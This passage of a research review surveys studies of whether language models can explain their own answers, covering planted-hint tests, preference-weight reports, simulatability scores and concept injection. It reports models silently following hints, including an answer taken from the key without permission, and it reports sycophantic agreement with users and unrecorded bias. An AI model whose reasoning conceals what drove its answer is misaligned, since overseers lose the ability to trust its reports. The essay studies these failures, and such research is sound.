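| Guo and colleagues | Yes | A version without the newly trained behaviour | Yes |
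| *Would this change your answer?* | Yes | A different model trained on the same behaviour | No |

Whether a model predicts itself better than others can probably depends mostly on the task. A general theory of AI assistants is useless for predicting the second letter of a model's next word, but the model might find that letter by starting to compute its answer. An outsider can learn from examples how often a model gives in to a user's objections, while the model would have to simulate a whole conversation to forecast its own response. Even Binder's models lost their advantage on that kind of question.

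Training matters because, without fine-tuning, a model usually answers questions about itself from what it has read about AI. Fine-tuning can teach it to connect those questions to its own behaviour, and Guo's results suggest that this connection can last when the behaviour changes. Even without such training, models seem to convey something about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

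None of the studies in the table compared a model that had learned to predict itself with another model that was both nearly identical and fully informed. Researchers could make two copies of a model, change the behaviour of one in an arbitrary way, and train the other to predict the changed copy's behaviour from a full record of the change. If the changed copy still predicted itself better, neither differences between the models nor missing information would explain its advantage.

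## Do language models name what changed their answers?

A model can predict its own answer correctly without being able to identify what will cause it. To check an explanation, researchers need to know the cause from another source, which they can arrange by adding a cause themselves.

### Planting a cause

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical test on 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It works like this:

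1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the model scores 25%. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they compared shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings with the effect of position. Unlike a shopper, a model can be given the same question with and without the hint, with no memory of the other trial.

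Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced the method for written reasoning in 2023. As Young describes it, they made the answers in a prompt's worked examples follow a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention these features.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

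Young adapted the same six hints and found much higher rates, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did little to predict the score. DeepSeek-R1, the same model as before, now scored 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them harder to leave out.

The scores also depend on the scoring method. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

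| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden label gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

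The professor's row suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. Similarly, a person who chose a flat to be near her sister might say "my sister lives nearby, but I took the flat for its kitchen", mentioning her sister without admitting that she was the reason.

Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without. Some models may have been close to evenly split between two options and might have switched after any small change to the prompt. In those cases, the hint wasn't really the cause, and omitting it from the explanation wasn't a mistake.

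Users often see only the final answer, which acknowledges hints much less than the reasoning does. Young's word search found terms connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer. When the hint appears only in the reasoning, the model has failed to disclose information it had already written down, which is little evidence of whether it could have identified the cause.

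### Less obvious causes

Newer models also fail to mention some hints they follow. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), three models answered medical questions that contained misleading cues. The cue they followed most often, a planted answer, was also the one they most often failed to mention.

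Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested subtler influences on 15 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The models responded to scenarios such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contained information about the user's leanings. This was either a plain summary of the leanings or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which a model could infer them. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, a program that a model can call to fetch things like email.

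For these researchers, a passing mention of the user's politics wasn't enough. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer. They also calculated how often an answer followed the user's preference without any such record:

Unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference, and its reasoning records the decision for 60% of those, unrecorded influence accounts for 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

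All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than through a user message. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. In a separate test, eleven of the models only had to say which way the material pointed. Each was right more than 80% of the time, so they could usually read the subtler cues. Telling models to explain how each source had shaped their answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four.

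These figures may overstate how often models fail to mention a cue that changed their answer. Each scenario had cues for both sides, so a model that picked a side regardless of the cue could still match it by chance. Gema and colleagues used only scenarios in which the model took no side without a cue. That rules out a firm prior opinion but doesn't prove that the cue decided which side the model took.

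In ordinary use, researchers haven't inserted the cause themselves, so they have to look for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search in which a model suggests features that might matter and a program varies them to see whether decisions change. The search then discards any feature that the reasoning mentions. Across seven models and three kinds of decision, it reproduced the earlier finding that gender and race affected hiring decisions without appearing in the reasoning. It also found influences that earlier researchers had missed, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

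*Would this change your answer?* describes an influence on a model's answers that few people would think to plant. Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The words "max" and "min" had misled it. Gemma typically did the arithmetic correctly and then stated a range that contradicted it, so even correct steps needn't be what produced the answer that follows.

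### Asking the model afterwards

Most of these tests examine reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Would this change your answer?* also tested post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after its answer. Two Qwen models judged people's conduct in Reddit posts after the user had offered an opinion, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that agreed with the user. They then showed each model its own verdicts and asked whether each would have been different without the user's opinion. Half of the verdicts would have been different.

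| Who answered | Said "yes" when the opinion had mattered | Said "yes" when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model always attributed its answer to the user's opinion and the larger one never did, regardless of whether the opinion had changed the answer. Training on thousands of examples of how prompt edits had changed a model's behaviour taught the smaller model to tell fairly well when the opinion had made a difference, even though the training didn't target hints like these. Claude Opus could also tell many of the cases apart from the conversation alone, so the conversation contained some of the relevant information.

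An explanation can name a real bias and still be poor evidence of insight. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match answers to their authors, then explained their reasoning after seeing the correct matches. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, a far higher share than any other model, but its guesses were also the most biased. It opened 108 of the explanations by thanking the user. Admitting to stereotyping is polite once someone has pointed out such a mistake, and a model could learn to do this from human conversation without examining how it had made its guess.

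### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation behind it, which they could partly trace. They built a more readable substitute for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku out of "features", components that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features led to a particular answer, then checked important steps by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

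When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other found the last digit using a fact Claude had in effect memorised, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Claude then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the trace showed a different one, though both use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5.

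Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal values until it produced the right numbers. That process didn't require the model to use the textbook method, or teach it to describe the method it had acquired. Like the party guest in Nisbett and Wilson's article, Claude was asked how it had done something and described how people generally do it.

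The evidence for the two paths is fairly good. The researchers found the same features whether the sum stood alone or came up in conversation. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when Claude worked out the year of a journal issue from its volume number, and replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But their tracing method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the substitute model it relies on is an imperfect copy, so they might have missed a weaker path that did carry the one. They also traced how Claude produced the answer, not the explanation, so they are inferring where the explanation came from.

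### Omissions, false causes and generic methods

An explanation that omits a cause may still be right about the causes it names. If a model switches to C after hearing about the professor and then offers a chemical argument for C, the argument may have played some part, but it wasn't enough without the professor. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an omission doesn't show where the explanation came from. The process that wrote the explanation may never have used the information about the professor, or it may have used it without mentioning it. These possibilities look the same in a transcript, so researchers have to examine the computation to tell them apart.

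Citing a false cause is a different mistake, and the usual planted-cause test can't detect it when the false cause is the hint. Young counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so a model that cited the hint every time would have scored 100%. The untrained Qwen3-8B always cited the hint, in this case the user's opinion, and the researchers could detect the mistake only because they had included cases in which that opinion made no difference.

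When a model describes a generic method, as Claude did with its sum, the description fits the task better than it fits what the model did, though it may not omit or invent any influence. One sign of this is an explanation that stays the same when the process changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases in which a model gave opposite answers to two versions of a prompt, one of which might, for example, wrongly describe someone as a politician. Excluding what the models said about their sources, their reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as their reasoning for matching ones. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly, from citing definite facts to admitting that it didn't know. Similar reasoning isn't always a fault, since opposite conclusions can share most of their background, but a reader can't learn from it what changed the answer.

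### Preferences that nobody could guess

Planted-cause tests mostly measure whether models mention an influence without being asked about it. Models might do better with a precise question, as people did when Morris and colleagues asked how much they had cared about each feature of a home. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) put such questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, after giving them preferences they couldn't have guessed from common sense.

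The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. The options always differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned the models on 50 of each character's choices without ever stating the weights. The models then made further choices as these characters in new conversations, and the researchers used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see any earlier choices, they said how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

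| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and the weights the models used | .84 | .87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | .54 | .50 |
| The same, with reports from the models before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |

The third row shows that general knowledge of what people like was almost useless. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. This training also helped with 100 new characters. The models had learned no special preferences for these characters, so they had to rely on their own ideas about questions such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

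This is close to the test Morris and colleagues wanted to run on people, and the models passed it reasonably well. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know how the models did it. Fine-tuning on the choices might have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect, without their inspecting the process that makes the choices.

The role-playing allows another explanation. Fine-tuning may have taught the models about a character, and they could consult that knowledge both to choose and to report. A reader who sees Macbeth turn down one high-ceilinged flat after another will likewise conclude that he dislikes high ceilings. To test for privileged access, the researchers would have needed a second model that learned from the same choices and then reported how heavily the first model weighed each feature. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's group also acknowledges that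 the method tests knowledge of lasting traits, not of the computation behind one answer. A model could report Macbeth's preferences perfectly and still give a wrong account of how it did a sum, as Claude did.

*Worth the Weight* gave Cash and Oppenheimer's test to 436 people and several models. They chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs, but three more advanced models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people. However, the test used the models' ordinary preferences, so they could have relied on a good theory of what buyers want both to choose and to report their weights. People may have arrived at their reports differently.

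*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) studied two models and found their choices consistent enough to predict many new ones from earlier ones. But the attribute a model named as most important only partly matched the one that drove its choices.

### Comparing the choice with the report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined whether a model that reports its weights accurately uses the same internal machinery to choose and to report. They taught Alibaba's open Qwen3 models random preferences in the same way, again without training them to report, and followed the largest, with 32 billion parameters, as it learned. Early in training, its choices already fitted the intended weights well (a correlation of .82), but its reports hardly matched the weights it was using (.25). Later in training, the correlation had risen to .92 for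 choices and .83 for reports. Smaller versions learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report their weights well under the same training.

The researchers then trained the early and late versions on a new character's preferences, storing what each learned in a small add-on to the network. They kept 32 pairs of add-ons, each pair trained on the same examples. With these add-ons, both versions chose well, but only the late version reported accurately.

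For every part of an add-on, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and, separately, how much it contributed to its reports. This gives two long lists of scores, which they compared as follows:

Attribution similarity = sum of (choice score × report score) / (√(sum of squared choice scores) × √(sum of squared report scores))

The similarity is 1 if choosing and reporting depend on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Suppose an add-on had only two parts. If the first contributed 3 to both choices and reports, and the second contributed nothing to either, the similarity would be 9 / (3 × 3) = 1. If only the first contributed to choices and only the second to reports, it would be 0.

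The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. A network computes in layers, each of which passes its results to the next, and this one has 64. The add-on contributed most to reports at layer 38 in both groups, but it contributed most to choices at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put its preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language machinery to use. In line with this, a 14-billion-value model that normally reported badly did much better when they confined its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

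Because such scores only estimate what each part does, the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is better evidence that reports and choices share a cause than a match between them, which a lucky guess could also produce.

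The result comes from a very restricted setting, with five attributes, preferences that add up, and small add-ons instead of whole models. In the main comparison, the accurate reporters were also built on a version with more training, which may explain some of the difference. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score can't show that a particular model is reporting badly. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right weights through some process that doesn't involve its choices. A human equivalent would be the renter who blames the kitchen because people generally like good kitchens, and happens to be right.

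## Do explanations help others predict the agent?

Atkinson and colleagues had to look inside a model to check its reports. Someone who has only the model's words can still test whether they help predict its behaviour. If the renter tells a friend she chose her flat for its kitchen, the friend should get better at predicting which other flats she would accept.

In a test of *counterfactual simulatability*, an observer sees an agent's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a changed version of that question, first without the agent's explanation and then with it. This differs from self-prediction, in which the agent makes the predictions itself.

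### Measuring the gain

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the test to language models and scored the predictions of observers who had read the explanation. But an observer may predict well without it, so later studies subtract that score:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

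Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers to 200 changed questions:

| What the observer reads besides the original answer (invented numbers) | Correct predictions | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 (70%) | | |
| An informative explanation | 160 (80%) | 10 points | 1/3 |
| "I weighed all the relevant factors with care" | 140 (70%) | 0 | 0 |
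| A misleading explanation | 130 (65%) | −5 points | −1/6 |

The explanation in the third row is fluent and may be true, but it gives the observer no reason to change a prediction. A misleading explanation gives the observer a reason to replace some correct predictions with wrong ones.

*Would this change your answer?* reports an explanation from Qwen3-8B that would mislead someone trying to predict its behaviour. The model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. An observer who believed the reasoning would have expected the model to keep picking the show.

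### Does it matter who writes the explanation?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the models read a person's record and judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. The researchers paired each record with another real record that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Five models served as observers.

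Every model's explanations helped on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the room for improvement.

An explanation might help others predict a model just by discussing heart disease sensibly. To check for this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

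The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is real but small, since observers got about nine-tenths of the benefit from an explanation by a model that had no information about the one they were predicting. The comparison also leaves out an outsider familiar with many of the model's earlier answers. A model could gain the advantage by stating its general opinions about heart disease, without examining how it reached this particular diagnosis.

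In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), explanations also helped an observer predict models that hadn't written them. The observer predicted how a model would answer a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. Reading Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama by 24 points and raised accuracy for two other models by an average of 18.2 points.

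One of their examples suggests why. The model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the observer, GPT-5 mini, first predicted the answer 1890. In its reasoning, the model noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine. After reading this, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning had helped the observer understand the passage, which would help it predict any competent reader's answer.

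### Feature lists and written reasons

In the June study, Hong and Roth mainly wanted to compare kinds of explanation. They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions. The models wrote all the explanations except the feature lists, which a separate program produced by altering parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the model's answer.

| What the observer read | Gain, in percentage points (range across the three models) |
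|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The program's findings, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A plain quotation of the right sentence was far more useful than a fluent rewrite, and also more useful than the model's own post-hoc explanation. So a reader who wanted to predict these models would have done better using the program's output than asking the models to explain their answers.

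Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always have such an advantage. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and found post-hoc explanations at least as helpful as reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' final explanations were more helpful than their reasoning, which was over five times as long.

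The difference is probably due to the tasks. Seeing the model work through a passage helps an observer predict its answer to another question about that passage. To predict its answer about a similar patient, the observer mainly needs to know which two or three features decided the first case, and these may be hard to find in 700 words of reasoning.

### Human readers

Most of these observers were language models. The January study also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

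Participants did best when they could match the new question to a criterion stated in the explanation. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

Model observers gained much more from explanations in the same study, about 30 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may have come from guessing more often. The model observers could decline to make a prediction, and before seeing the explanations, the weaker one was right on 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that declining counted as a wrong answer. If so, an explanation could raise an observer's score just by making it more likely to answer.

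On the questions that people had judged, the model observer made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The human study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the two-point gain is a rough estimate. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a model will help a person. An explanation that makes readers much more confident but hardly more accurate may leave them worse off.

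### Explanations that mislead

*Would this change your answer?*, from August, studied odd behaviour that researchers had found in models' responses to real users, such as the mistake over "max" and "min". Five observers, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Reading explanations from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not make their predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone.

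The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of reports of what had caused their behaviour, along with the experiments that supported each cause. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many were wrong. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation, so wrong claims could mislead it on more predictions that it would otherwise have got right.

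Untrained explanations can also make an observer's predictions worse. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, looked at questions on which a planted hint had changed a model's answer. The normalised gain was −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B and −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B, though the Qwen result is compatible with no effect. If an explanation leaves out the hint and argues for the answer on other grounds, the observer has reason to expect the same answer when the hint is gone.

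Even when explanations improve predictions on average, many can still be misleading. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, all five observers predicted the model's behaviour incorrectly after reading its explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

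Those percentages slightly overstate the harm, because they include cases the observers would have got wrong anyway. But explanations of the car dilemmas were generally poor. They had an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's scored −30.4%.

A model's stated confidence is some guide to how much its explanation helps observers. High-confidence explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 points and low-confidence ones by 4.5, even though the models' diagnoses and other answers were no more often correct when the models were confident.

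### Why the findings conflict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Would this change your answer?* reached nearly opposite conclusions, and the August researchers suspect that the test questions account for the difference. A record contains a limited number of features, so an explanation that names the important ones can help people predict the model's answers in many similar cases. In open conversations, the cause of an answer might be a word or list position that the model never mentions.

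The changed question also has to be close enough to the original for the explanation to help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that gains shrank as the records differed in more features. In an example it cites, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. An observer can't use that explanation to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that also depends on how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

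Strong observers usually gain less from explanations, partly because they have less room to improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. Room to improve explains only part of this difference, because the weaker observers also closed a larger share of the gap between their original accuracy and a perfect score (about a third, compared with less than a quarter). The stronger observers had probably already worked out some of what the explanations contained.

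The original answer alone can also help observers predict the next one. The smallest Qwen model chose the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset, so an observer who had seen one answer could guess the next with little need for an explanation. When the researchers compared its explanations with a baseline in which observers hadn't seen the original answer, it showed the largest gain in prediction of all the Qwen models.

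Observers may also rely too little or too much on the model's original answer, and explanations can correct this. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, observers without explanations expected too many changes. They wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. In the January study, observers tended instead to repeat the original answer, and explanations made them less likely to do so, especially when that answer had been wrong. Some of the measured gain therefore depends on the observers' habits as well as the quality of the explanations.

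An observer can predict a model's answers without learning anything about the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had model observers predict how other models would classify texts, for example by the occupation of the person in a biography. On several datasets, observers who knew only the task and the category names were right more than 70% of the time, mostly by classifying the texts themselves.

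One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the observer has to learn how the model uses them. Poché and colleagues found that an "explanation" revealing only which category each label stood for beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the model decided. They recommend always including such an explanation as a comparison, and testing observers on more of the model's mistakes, which are harder to predict by solving the task.

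### Rewarding explanations that help

If a useful explanation is one that helps an observer, developers can train models to write them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning that models write before answering. In the version with planted hints, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and the same question without it.
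2. An observer sees the first answer and predicts the second, once with the model's reasoning and once without.
3. If the observer predicts correctly with the reasoning, the reasoning becomes an example to imitate. If not, it becomes an example to avoid. The training takes into account whether the reasoning corrected a wrong prediction or spoiled a right one.
4. When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to find a version that works.

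The reward doesn't penalise a model for following a hint. It favours reasoning that makes this clear when it happens and doesn't claim it when it hasn't. To score both, Hase and Potts used:

Monitoring score = √(share of real influences detected × (1 − share of false alarms))

This score rose by 31 to 48 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on four datasets. On one, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the observer detected 87% of influences, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

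In one case, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt included the user's opinion that she had not. Before training, the model agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it mentioned the user's opinion but didn't admit to following it, and it justified the answer by calling the act minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. An observer could now tell that the model would have said she was wrong if the prompt hadn't included the user's opinion.

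The improvement was much smaller when the changed question was a related one, such as the same question about a different substance. Accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with these questions, and it helped only a little with hints *against* an answer, where another model's score rose from 53% to 57%. The models learned to report some kinds of influence very well, but there is little sign that they became better at explaining themselves in general.

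### Good predictions from a false account

A true explanation can score zero if it's too vague to support a prediction. Suppose a model says that it considered a patient's age. Even if that's true, an observer can't tell whether the model would change its diagnosis for a patient ten years older. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* calls such cases "unsimulatable" and lets the observer make no prediction. It scores explanations on precision (how often the resulting predictions are right) and generality (how wide a range of new cases the observer can predict). *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) adapts both measures to longer answers, where the observer predicts what information the answer will contain.

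*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce its answer and still omit a hint that influenced that answer. Such reasoning would pass a test of prediction but fail a test that looks for the hint. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such conflicts arise because the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons a test should make.

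As with self-prediction, an account can be false and still predict well. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also judges explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model, gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If this is accurate, it's a useful warning about a bad policy. But if the model actually responds to signs of danger, and every dangerous request in the test contains the word, observers who believed the explanation would be wrong only about harmless requests that contain it, such as one for a bath bomb recipe.

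Some false accounts even imply the right behaviour. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's point that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, Claude's claim that it had "carried the 1" was false, because it used two parallel paths, but it implies the correct answer to every sum. An observer who can add would predict those answers equally well without the explanation, so its predictive gain would be about zero, as would that of a correct description of the two paths.

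## Can a report be checked against the internal state?

Prediction tests can't distinguish a true account of a process from a false one that implies the same behaviour. But in a language model, researchers can set part of the internal state, so they know what a correct report would be. Nobody can do this with a person. The surgeons who produced an urge to move by stimulating the brain came fairly close, but they couldn't make a patient think of something specific, such as bread, and then ask what she was thinking about.

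### Injecting a concept

Lindsey introduced the method, called *concept injection*, in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes it as "targeted digital neurosurgery". It works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. The remaining list of numbers, called a vector, stands for the concept.
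2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While it reads the question and answers, add the vector to its activations at the chosen layer.
5. Have another model score the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

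The change in step 4 is simple arithmetic:

New activations = old activations + strength × (activations for this word − average for other words)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 4, 1 and 2 for "bread" and averaged 1, 1 and 3 for other words. Subtracting the averages would give the vector (3, 0, −1), and injecting it at strength 2 would add 6, 0 and −2 to the layer's activations.

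Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Weaker injections often went unnoticed, and stronger ones dominated the answer, so that a model injected with "vegetables" might only say that vegetables were good for it. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

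Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, including that a report be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The scoring rule about order is meant to ensure the last of these, since a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from the word that something was wrong.

Lindsey's fourth criterion, "metacognitive representation", requires the model to register something about its state before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought makes this shortcut harder, because making "love" more likely does not in itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey admits that this evidence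 is indirect and that he hasn't identified such a representation.

He also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are verified. Claude may have been embellishing when it added that an injected thought felt "overly intense".

### A push towards "yes"

Injecting a vector might produce a "yes" without the model detecting anything, because the injection disturbs the network and could make the usual "no" less likely. After the "yes", the injected vector is still active and makes "bread" a likely next word.

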